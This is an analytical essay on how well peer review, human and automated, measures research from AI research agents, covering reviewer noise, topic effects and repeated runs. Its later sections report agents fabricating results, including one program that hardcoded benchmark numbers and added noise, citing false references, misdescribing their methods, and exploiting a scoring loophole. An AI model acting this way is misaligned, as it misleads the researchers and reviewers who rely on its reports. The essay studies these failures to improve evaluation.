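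The tuning accounts for only about five percentage points of the 35% acceptance rate. Without it, Weng and colleagues found a rate of 29.8%, almost the same as for the human preprints. Those five points put CycleResearcher ahead of the preprints, but they are hard to interpret. CycleResearcher invented its experimental results, so it may have learned from the tuning which kinds of results CycleReviewer scored highly.

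Scores from other reviewers give some idea of how much of CycleResearcher's lead over the AI Scientist was real. Miyai and colleagues ran published papers from both systems through DeepReviewer, and Weng and colleagues asked three human experts to score ten papers from each. The CycleResearcher papers given to the experts were those CycleReviewer had picked as the best of 100.

| Reviewer | CycleResearcher papers | CycleResearcher score | AI Scientist score | Lead |
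|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | No selection | 5.36 | 4.31 | 1.05 |
| DeepReviewer | Published examples | 3.92 | 3.30 | 0.62 |
| CycleReviewer | Best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.31 | 2.71 |
| Human experts | Best of 100 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

DeepReviewer gave both systems lower scores, so most of CycleResearcher's drop from 5.36 to 3.92 isn't evidence of tuning. CycleResearcher's lead over the other system is more informative. It shrank by about 40% with DeepReviewer's scores, and by more than half among the best-of-100 papers when people did the scoring. CycleResearcher stayed ahead in both cases, so some of its advantage was probably real. The samples are small, though, and the reviewers didn't all score the same papers.

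CycleReviewer scored the best-of-100 papers well above accepted conference papers, 7.02 against 5.69. But the experts gave them 4.8, below the average of 5.5 that ICLR's reviewers gave all submissions in 2024, including rejected ones.

Authors can also adapt a single paper to its reviewers, and some may have done so when they revised their papers at ICAIS 2025. The conference's platform, built by Pan and colleagues, also lets an automated research system read the reviews of its paper and upload new versions, so the whole cycle can run without a person.

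Scores may have risen because the authors fixed real problems, or because they learned what the AI reviewers score highly. Some of the rise could also be luck. Authors with unusually low first scores had the most reason to revise, and their papers would tend to score higher on a second review even without changes. Resubmitting some papers unchanged would show how large this effect is.

Developers can fairly reply that human researchers also revise after peer review, and that their papers often get better. A review that points out a missing experiment helps the research if that experiment is then run, whether a person or a program wrote the review. It would therefore be unreasonable to discount every improvement that follows an automated review.

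A fresh reviewer, one not involved in training the system or in choosing or revising the papers, can help show whether revision improved the research. It should score the papers before and after revision, without knowing which version is which. If the research improved, the fresh reviewer's scores should rise along with the original reviewer's. If only the original reviewer's scores rise, the system has probably adapted to that reviewer. ScientistTwo's first round of revisions raised its acceptance rate with both reviewers, but the second raised it only with the reviewer it was revising for.

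The fresh reviewer also needs to be different enough from the original. DeepReviewer and CycleReviewer share some developers and were both trained on human reviews, so they may favor some of the same qualities in a paper. Miyai and colleagues used two more distinct reviewers, revising their papers with reviewers running on GPT-4o and scoring them with DeepReviewer. Agents4Science rejected the papers they submitted from an earlier version of their system. Its reviewers praised the technical work but found only small improvements and too few comparisons with other methods.

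If developers change the system after a disappointing score from a new reviewer and test it again with the same reviewer, they have begun tuning to that reviewer as well, and its later scores are no longer a fresh test.

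## How reliable is acceptance when people do the reviewing?

Human decisions must be repeatable to be a good standard for judging automated reviewers. The most direct way to test this is to send the same papers to two separate committees, as NeurIPS has done twice.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the conference's chairs picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, and two independent committees fully reviewed each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 were accepted by both.

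The conference ran a larger version in 2021, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). This time the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99, exactly one accepted 203, and neither accepted 580. The committees disagreed on only 23.0% of the papers, but 50.6% of all acceptances went to papers that the other committee rejected.

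Those two figures seem to conflict until we scale the results down to 100 papers:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| First committee rejects | 11 | 66 | 77 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The committees disagree on 12 + 11 = 23 papers, or 23% of the pool. But the first committee accepted only 23 papers, and the second rejected 12 of them, about half. In general, if each committee accepts a share a of the papers and they disagree on a share d, each rejects a fraction d / (2a) of the papers the other accepted. Here that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 51%.

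Most of the agreement was on rejections. The committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but two committees that each accepted 22.7% at random would have agreed on 65%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the 2021 committees it was about 0.35. The correction can make a large difference. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct, but their kappa was only 0.12 because they judged nearly all the criticisms correct.

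Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The people who had overseen the conflicting decisions said in 48% of their survey responses that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

The two committees agreed least on which papers belonged in the top tier, those chosen for talks and "spotlights". If NeurIPS had accepted only these papers, one committee would have picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common. A developer who presents a spotlight as stronger evidence than an ordinary acceptance is relying on a less repeatable decision.

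Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances. A paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 49% for a paper accepted by one committee. Suppose one automated research system has ten papers accepted and another has ten rejected. If the papers are typical of those two groups, a second committee would accept about five from the first system and one or two from the second. The first system is probably better, but by much less than the difference between ten acceptances and none.

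Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked the papers' citations. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks because, as with MLReplicate's ten papers, looking only at accepted papers can hide a correlation. Citations also measure attention more than soundness.

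### Crowding near the acceptance bar

ICLR has never run such an experiment, but it publishes its reviewers' ratings. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used the first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027 to estimate how much a review reveals about a paper. In their model, a reviewer's reading of a paper is

x = s + e

where s is the paper's quality, with a variance of 1, and e is that reviewer's own error, with a variance of v. Two readings of the same paper then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + v). "Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, including any shared tastes.

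Arbuzov and colleagues estimated v by comparing the variation among ratings of the same paper with the variation between papers. They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by first-round rating, and reran it with new reviewers.

| ICLR | Papers | Correlation between two readings | Accepted list repeated in a rerun | Papers in the top tenth rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
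| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

Accepting papers at random would repeat 32% of the list.

Differences between papers made up 24% of the total variance in ratings in 2023 (0.73 / 3.00) and 19% in 2025 (0.49 / 2.54). The share fell because the variance between papers dropped by about a third, while the variance among ratings of the same paper dropped by only about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05.

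High ratings had become rarer, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. One harsh reviewer can decide whether a paper near the threshold is accepted, but makes little difference to a paper far above it. The ratings can't show whether the submissions had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

In the simulation, two other changes account for nearly all of the larger drop in the repeated share in 2027. ICLR moved from six rating levels to four, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1 in the ratings available by early November.

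Adding reviews is the obvious remedy, but the returns shrink quickly. If two panels each average n reviews, the correlation between their averages is n / (n + v). With the 2027 value of v, 4.21, this gives:

| Reviews per panel | Correlation between two panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 38 | 0.90 |

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that going back to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewing and would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar simulation in which going from two reviewers to four cut disagreement between committees by 5 to 8 percentage points.

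There is good evidence that first-round ratings have become less informative, but the claim about acceptances in the paper's title is less certain. This is because ICLR makes its decisions after authors reply and reviewers discuss the papers, and Huang found no robust trend in the final scores from 2017 to 2025.

In 2025 the correlation between two reviewers' scores for a paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. Some of that increase may come from reviewers moving towards each other without learning anything about the paper. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes that depended only on the first-round scores, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. Only a two-committee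 experiment at ICLR could show how much its acceptances have changed.

### Different odds in different research areas

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, which estimated a separate acceptance bar for each ICLR topic, also compared the topics' acceptance rates. Across 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026, the rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. Differences in submission quality could explain that range, so the analysis also compared papers with the same average score. Among 2026 papers scoring about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rates between two topics was 6.2 percentage points.

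With all six years combined, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% at a score of about 5.0, and the five least successful had 6.6%, an eightfold difference. But choosing the extremes from 55 topics exaggerates the gap, as noted in the analysis. Some of the 6.2-point median gap could also be chance. If each topic had 75 papers at that score and the same 30% acceptance rate, random variation alone would produce a median gap of about 5 points. In tests of all the topics together, topic was still associated with acceptance after accounting for score, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.03, so the effect is probably real but modest for most pairs of topics.

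Acceptance rates can differ at equal scores even when the decisions are fair. Reviewers in one field may score more generously than those in another, or the people making the decisions may know something that the scores don't reflect.

An automated research system can look better than another because of its topics. In 2026, ten emerging topics, such as language models that judge other models' work, had an average acceptance rate of 32.5%, compared with 24.6% for ten declining topics, such as graph neural networks. The median scores in the two groups were almost the same. If system A wrote only about the emerging topics, system B wrote only about the declining ones, and each did exactly as well as other authors on its topics, A's acceptance rate would be about eight percentage points higher even if its research were no better.

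One correction is to compare each system's acceptance rate with the usual rate for its topics, which would make A and B equal. This is fair if people assigned the topics, but some systems, such as FARS, chose their own, and choosing a promising topic is part of a researcher's skill. Developers who want to measure that skill should report both the raw and adjusted rates. The ICLR figures also come from human decisions, so they may be a poor baseline for automated reviewers, which may accept papers on different topics more often.

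### Is matching human agreement enough?

People draw two opposite lessons from disagreement among reviewers. The first is that an automated reviewer is good enough if it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. Yamada and colleagues defend the AI Scientist's reviewer this way. Bao and colleagues likewise report that a model trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses "exceeded inter-reviewer agreement".

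No reviewer can predict the random part of another reviewer's score, so near-perfect agreement is not a reasonable expectation. With the 2027 value of v, even the scores of a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only 0.44 with those of a single human reviewer.

An automated reviewer should be compared with human reviewers of the same papers. Agreement between ICLR reviewers fell between 2023 and 2025, largely because the papers' ratings moved closer together, so an automated reviewer tested on the 2023 papers would look too good compared with human reviewers of the 2025 papers. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on ICLR papers but took their figures for human reviewers from NeurIPS.

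The second lesson is that matching a noisy standard proves little. Two reviewers can agree because both recognise good research or because they make the same mistakes. If a and b are the correlations of their scores with the true quality of the research, and c is the correlation between their errors, the correlation between their scores is

r = ab + c√(1 − a²)√(1 − b²)

Suppose a human reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.44 with true quality. Three very different automated reviewers would agree with that person equally well:

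| Automated reviewer | Correlation with true quality (a) | Correlation between errors (c) | Agreement with the human (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as well as the human, with separate errors | 0.44 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Judges half as well, with some shared errors | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Cannot judge quality, but shares some human tastes | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A second human with separate errors would also have a correlation of 0.19 with the first, so all three pass the test of matching human agreement. The last one might just reward fluent writing, which many people also like. Cortes and Lawrence give a more extreme example, in which two committees both choose papers by the number of references and so make consistent decisions that aren't correct.

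In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports an average correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, and 0.14 between two human scores. The AI reviewers therefore agreed with humans about as much as humans agreed with each other. But the scores from the two AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.49, which suggests that AI reviewers have something in common that human reviewers do not.

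If paper quality were the only thing linking the models' scores to each other and to human scores, the models' correlations with human scores (0.26 and 0.12) would imply a correlation of about 0.2 between the models. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the observed correlation of 0.49 is well above it. The extra agreement could come from shared errors or from real strengths and flaws that people overlook. Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind wouldn't remove shared errors, because averaging only cancels errors that differ between reviewers.

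The second lesson is closer to the truth, although agreement with human reviewers is still useful. An organiser who wants to accept roughly the same papers at a lower cost needs to know how well an automated reviewer reproduces human decisions. But to show that a system's research is good, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) runs one such check by planting errors in real papers and counting how many each reviewer finds. On a set of astrophysics papers, the correlations between AI reviewers' detections were between 0.2 and 0.54, where 0 means they found the same errors only as often as their overall detection rates would predict. Two of the systems, a single model call and an agent with tools, used the same prompt and had a correlation of 0.48. AI reviewers therefore tend to miss some of the same errors. Because the planted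 errors are known, this test can also reveal an error that every reviewer misses. In a comparison of the reviewers' scores, that shared miss would count as perfect agreement.

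## Do different systems succeed on the same topics?

A developer who reports an acceptance rate usually wants readers to expect similar results on new topics. Which topics each system succeeds on matters for this, as well as how many. If several systems succeed on the same few topics, those topics are probably easier, and the ranking of the systems should be similar on other topics. But the ranking may depend on which topics the benchmark includes if each system succeeds on different ones. Gaddipati and colleagues report that the systems in MLReplicate succeeded on different topics, which they call "low cross-system consistency".

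### Counting the shared topics

The only evidence for this claim is a sentence that contradicts itself. It states that no topic led to acceptances for more than one system, and then that one topic (chatbots that take a more active part in long conversations) led to acceptances for two.

Neither statement fits MLReplicate's totals. Ten papers on eight topics were accepted, and each system wrote at most one paper per topic. At least two topics must therefore have had accepted papers from two systems each, or one topic from three.

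AI Researcher's only accepted paper, probably the off-topic one on personalised recommendations, might explain the discrepancy. If Gaddipati and colleagues left it out of the comparison, and every topic had at least one acceptance, the other nine papers would need only one shared topic. But they don't mention leaving anything out or give a table of acceptances by topic, so the discrepancy remains and we don't know how many topics the systems shared.

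We can still work out how much overlap to expect if the topic made no difference. Agent Laboratory had five acceptances, and the other three successful systems had either 3, 1 and 1 or 2, 2 and 1. Suppose they had 3, 1 and 1, and each system's acceptances fell on random topics. The chances of success on any given topic would then be 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The chance that no system succeeds on it is 735/4096, and the chance that exactly one does is 1876/4096. The chance that at least two succeed is therefore

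1 − (735 + 1876) / 4096 = 0.363

Over eight topics, that gives an average of 2.9 shared topics, and 2, 2 and 1 give the same average. Two shared topics would be slightly below average, but two or fewer would occur by chance 28–29% of the time.

The number of shared topics is also a poor measure of consistency. Suppose the acceptances were 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the systems agreed perfectly on which topics were easy. All four would succeed on the easiest topic, three would succeed on the next easiest, and Agent Laboratory alone would succeed on three more. Only two topics would be shared, fewer than chance would produce. Counting pairs of systems that succeed on the same topic is better, because a topic shared by four systems then counts as six pairs.

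| Pattern, with 5, 2, 2 and 1 acceptances | Shared topics | Pairs of systems sharing a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agreement on which topics are easy | 2 | 9 |
| Topic makes no difference (average) | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| As few shared pairs as possible | 2 | 2 |

Even with this better measure, eight topics are too few to show that the systems agree less often than they would by chance. The minimum of two pairs would occur 8–9% of the time if the topic made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Moderate agreement is also hard to detect. Two systems that each succeed on 30% of topics would both succeed on 9% of topics by chance. If the true overlap were 15%, a benchmark would need about 100 topics to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

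### What goes into one score

A mixed pattern of acceptances like MLReplicate's has at least four possible causes:

- **Different strengths.** Tiny Scientist handled simple text classification well but crashed when its plan called for images.
- **Run-to-run variation.** A system can write a good paper on a topic one day and a bad one the next.
- **Reviewer noise.** Reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so even identical papers from two systems could get different decisions.
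- **Unequal inputs.** Agent Laboratory had detailed notes on every topic, while AI Researcher had only a title and a reading list.

We can separate these causes by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + topic + fit + run + reviewer error

The system term is how far above or below average a system scores across all topics. The topic term is how far above or below average the systems as a group score on a topic. Fit is how much better or worse a system does on a topic than those two terms predict. The run term covers the luck of one attempt, such as a good idea or a bug that nobody caught. Reviewer error is the difference between the score a paper got and the average it would get from many similar reviews.

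There is no separate term for differences in the inputs that systems receive. Instructions that help a system on every topic raise its system term, and notes that are unusually helpful on one topic raise the system's fit for that topic.

Suppose system A scores 6 on topic 1 and 4 on topic 2, while system B scores 4 and 6. Both systems average 5 and so do both topics, so the system and topic terms are zero. A's score on topic 1 is still one point above average. That point could come from fit, run or reviewer error, and only further tests could tell them apart:

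| Source of the extra point | A's first score on topic 1 | Same paper reviewed twice more | Two new papers by A on topic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Run | 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Reviewer error | 6 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |

The first score is the same in every row, and it is the only score available for each topic in a benchmark with one run and one review per topic. MLReplicate had several reviews of each paper, which helps estimate reviewer error, but only one run per topic. Gaddipati and colleagues note that the human scores for Agent Laboratory varied a lot between topics. The system may suit some topics better than others, or some of its runs may just have gone well and others badly. Two more Agent Laboratory runs on each of the eight topics would have cost about $15, plus the cost of reviewing the papers.

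### Three runs on each topic

ResearchArena did include repeats: Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, using models from early 2026, each had three runs on each of 13 topics. In the Stanford reviewer scores that Zhang and colleagues published, papers by the same agent on the same topic had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. An analysis of variance, a standard way of splitting differences between scores by source, gives this breakdown:

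| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.35 | 36% |
| Topic | 0.06 | 6% |
| Fit | About 0 | About 0% |
| Run and reviewer error | 0.57 | 58% |

More than half of the variation comes from differences between runs of the same agent on the same topic. The estimate for fit is uncertain, and the true value could be as high as about 0.2. Each paper had only one Stanford review, so we can't split the last row any further.

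After we adjust for each agent's average score, the correlation between two runs on the same topic is only about 0.1, whether the runs come from the same agent or from different agents. A high score for Claude Code on a topic is therefore a weak predictor of its next score on that topic.

Claude Code's three papers on generative models scored 3.1, 6.3 and 6.3. Each had a different idea, and the choice of idea is one source of chance variation between runs. Scores can also differ when the idea is almost the same. Two of Claude Code's papers on compiler optimisation used the Shapley value, a mathematical tool, to measure how optimisation steps affect each other, and both called the method ShapleyPass. One scored 5.6 and the other 4.5.

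With a threshold of 6, Claude Code succeeded in at least one run on six topics, but it did not succeed in all three runs on any of them. Codex succeeded on two topics. The table shows what the results would have been if each run had been the only one.

| Run | Topics passed by Claude Code | Topics passed by Codex | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language processing, operating systems | Datasets and benchmarks | 0 |
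| 2 | Datasets and benchmarks, generative models, probabilistic methods | Datasets and benchmarks | 1 |
| 3 | Causal learning, generative models, operating systems | Datasets and benchmarks, language processing | 0 |

Claude Code's passed topics varied between runs, so a single run isn't enough to conclude that the two agents succeed on different topics. Its first two runs had no passed topics in common, and its third shared one with each of them. Across all three runs, Claude Code passed at least once on both topics that Codex passed, but that isn't strong evidence of agreement, because it would happen 19% of the time by chance.

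Codex scored higher than Claude Code on five topics in the first run, two in the second and three in the third. It won only two topics more than once. Claude Code's average score was 0.52 points higher. With that gap, random variation would put Codex ahead on about four of the 13 topics in each run even if neither system were better suited to particular topics. Codex's wins are therefore weak evidence that it is stronger on certain topics.

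Datasets and benchmarks was Kimi Code's best topic and tied for Claude Code's best. Codex also did well there, scoring 6.3, 6.2 and 6.3. The topic may have been easier for all three systems, or the Stanford reviewer may have scored papers about benchmarks more generously.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a run produced better research. Across the three runs on each topic, the Stanford reviewer's scores had almost no correlation with the average scores from the three agents that also read the code. The manuscript and the code may have provided different evidence about the research, or both sets of scores may have contained a lot of error.

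### Repeated runs with one underlying model

ScientistOne also had three runs on each of the five problems in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. ScholarPeer accepted six of its 15 papers, including the highest-scoring one on four of the problems. Since each of those four had at least one of the six acceptances, at most one could have had all three papers accepted. The decision therefore differed between runs on at least three problems.

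This is about what we'd expect if the problem made no difference. If every paper had a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected number of problems with mixed decisions would be

5 × (1 − 0.4³ − 0.6³) = 3.6

With only five problems, we can't rule out that some were easier than others.

Meng and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how the papers described their results. The rejected papers tended to exaggerate, for example by calling a solution "near-optimal", while the accepted ones made more careful claims from the same data. This may explain why three papers on load balancing scored 1, 3 and 8. The solutions can vary much less than the papers' scores. On transaction scheduling, the solutions from the three runs scored between 3,636 and 3,906 on the benchmark's own measure, a spread of about 7%. A change in wording may therefore change the decision even when the technical result is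 similar.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Two papers can get similar review scores even if they reach opposite answers to the same question. A reviewer could give both a 6 if both looked well argued. Several studies from 2026 measure such disagreement directly by giving many agents the same data and comparing their answers.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for an S&P 500 index fund. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses about the market, such as whether trading volume had changed over time. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the answers about volume. Both measures are reasonable, and they can move in opposite directions when the share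 price rises.

Some of these choices depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation (how strongly each price change correlates with the previous one), while all those on Claude Opus 4.6 used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over different lengths of time. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. If a benchmark had run each model only once, its readers could easily have mistaken these differences in method for disagreement about the market itself.

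Stable habits like these affect the system term if they help or hurt equally on every topic, and they affect fit if they help only on some. In ResearchArena, 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies, while 79% of Kimi Code's papers proposed new methods. The near-zero estimate for fit suggests that neither style earned especially high scores on particular topics, though reviewers' scores may not reflect differences that matter for the conclusions.

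Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the agents' work. After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of answers stayed almost the same. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and their answers became much more alike within some groups, mainly because they copied the reports rather than working out which measure was better. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

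Specifying the quantity to be estimated doesn't remove the disagreement. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses using four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents had to estimate a specified quantity on each of three datasets, about red cards in soccer, the effect of AI tools on programmers' speed, and television news and political views. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Even among those that passed, independent runs often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In the television study, their estimates of the effect differed in direction as well as size.

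The instructions also made a large difference. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, while others told the agent to search aggressively for support. With the aggressive prompts, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset. Auditing reduced this gap but didn't remove it. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

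More detailed instructions can make agents' answers more alike. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Agent Laboratory's detailed notes may similarly have made its MLReplicate results more consistent as well as better.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The study covered political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents also explored different sets of analyses, so they differed in more than how they worded their reports.

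Human researchers disagree in similar ways. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses a dataset on which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers who opposed immigration tended to make methodological choices that moved their estimates in one direction. In twenty runs of Claude Code and Codex, the agents did not shift on those choices, so AI agents can disagree for different reasons than people do.

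Agents can also agree with each other because they overlook the same options. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams chose for similar questions. The agents were asked for an average yearly change, which may have encouraged them to fit a trend.

Disagreements are hard to trace to particular choices, because nobody can list every relevant choice in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses didn't fit their fixed list of categories. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

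### New topics and changed rankings

Low consistency makes it harder to predict how a system will do on a new topic. Claude Code averaged 5.45 in ResearchArena, but its scores vary enough between topics, runs and reviews that about 95% of its papers on similar new topics would score between 3.9 and 7.0. Codex had a lower average but would outscore Claude Code on a new topic of this kind about 31% of the time. The average is useful to someone who plans to run a system on hundreds of topics, but much less useful for predicting how one project will turn out.

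Rankings also become less reliable, and repeated runs only partly fix this. The table shows how often Codex would finish ahead of Claude Code on a benchmark of eight topics, given their average gap in ResearchArena. The second row uses the highest plausible value for fit.

| Variance in fit | One run per topic | Three runs per topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 5% |

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but a benchmark needs more topics to correct for a list that happens to suit one system. Systems with closer average scores than Claude Code and Codex would swap places more often. A pass-or-fail result also makes rankings less stable because it ignores how far each paper was from the acceptance threshold.

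Systems can have different strengths, so low consistency doesn't by itself mean that a benchmark is bad. CycleResearcher, for example, runs no experiments, so it might do relatively well on position papers and badly on topics that need new data. A benchmark that shows such differences can help people match a system to a task. If every system succeeded on exactly the same topics, the benchmark could only rank them by overall ability.

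A benchmark can show that these strengths are real only if they reappear when the systems repeat the topics. MLReplicate ran each system once per topic, so its mixed pattern of acceptances could reflect real specialisation, luck, or both.

Consistent results across systems don't prove that a benchmark is good either. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, three of the five systems independently found the same loophole in a problem about arranging tables of data. Their code rearranged values between columns to raise the score, and the benchmark's software didn't detect it. All three systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be one reason they found the same loophole.

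## Does an accepted paper report sound research?

Research is sound if the experiments took place, the reported numbers come from them, the paper describes the method that the researchers really used, and the conclusions follow from the results. A manuscript-only reviewer can judge the conclusions from the text, at least in part, but has to take the rest on trust. Automated research systems have produced papers that fail on each of those points:

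- CycleResearcher runs no experiments, yet at least one of its papers passed in MLReplicate.
- An AI Scientist v2 paper about placing language models on processors reported a score of 25.39. When Meng and colleagues checked, the code submitted with the paper had scored 22.79, and the higher number came from a side experiment in the same run.
- A ScientistOne paper about network costs described "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

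Papers with no real experiments behind them can receive high acceptance rates from automated reviewers, as *BadScientist* (2025) reports.

Human reviewers also miss fabrication that they could find without the code. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 contained fabricated citations. That is about 1%, counting only the cases that someone later found. A reviewer could have caught many of them with a search engine.

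### Reviews with access to the code

ResearchArena's second stage tested what reviewers find when they can check a manuscript against its code, logs and result files. Zhang and colleagues had each of the three agents, Claude Code (Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), review all 117 papers, including its own, producing 351 reviews. The agents could read the files but not change them, and they looked up the references online. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper together with its files and reviews. They focused on integrity, since a number either matches the results file or doesn't, and left novelty to the automated reviewers.

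The researchers looked for three types of failure. Fabricated results include reported numbers that don't match the output files, described settings or components that don't match the code, and false references. Underpowered experiments are too small for the question, such as a test on one small dataset where several are usual. A plan/execution mismatch means the agent left out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method.

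| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only (Stanford reviewer) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs (three agents) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Drop in score | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Papers that didn't match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
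| Papers with a plan/execution mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |

These categories are broad. A real reference with the wrong publication details counts as false, and a wrongly reported setting counts as a mismatch, so the 77% for Kimi Code doesn't mean that it invented the results of 77% of its papers.

One of Kimi Code's papers reported invented results. It proposed a way of adapting image-recognition models to new conditions, but its program contained the benchmark results as fixed numbers and produced each "run" by adding random variation to them, without testing a model. The published results matched the prewritten values almost exactly, and several analyses in the paper had no code at all. The Stanford reviewer, working from the manuscript alone, gave the paper 4.4, slightly above Kimi Code's average. The reviewers with access to the files gave it 2.7.

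The best agent depends on what the reviewer checks. Claude Code leads on the manuscripts and has the fewest underpowered experiments, but Codex is far ahead on honest reporting, partly because it attempted less. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. Kimi Code comes last on every row about quality or integrity. It planned the most experiments but spent the least time on its projects, about four hours each.

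The near tie between Claude Code and Codex in the reviews with code also depends on the reviewer. Claude Code and Kimi Code both scored Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's, while Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's. Codex may have favoured its own work or given more weight to the mismatches in Claude Code's papers.

The reviewers changed when the code was made available, so the drops in score can't be attributed to seeing the code alone. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave them 5.7. A panel of reviewers like Kimi Code would have scored the papers higher than the Stanford tool did, even with access to the code. The drops are also a poor measure of fabrication, since the scores for Claude Code and Kimi Code fell by almost the same amount despite very different rates of mismatch.

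Comparing topics within each agent's papers is more informative. Eight of the 13 topics required a graphics processor (GPU), and experiments on these are harder to run correctly. On those topics, Codex's scores were 0.66 points lower with the code than without it, while the difference on the other five was 0.02. Kimi Code's scores dropped by 1.12 on the GPU topics and 0.43 on the others. The same reviewers scored both groups, so a harsher panel can't easily explain the larger drops on GPU topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPU topics, such as computer vision, are established fields in which an agent can easily write a polished paper even when its experiments are incomplete.

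Reviewers with access to the files may not use them well. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed results on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The reviewers with code access gave it an average score of 5.3, among the highest in the study. At least one of them must have given it a 6 or more, although their instructions were to reject papers with numbers that contradicted the files.

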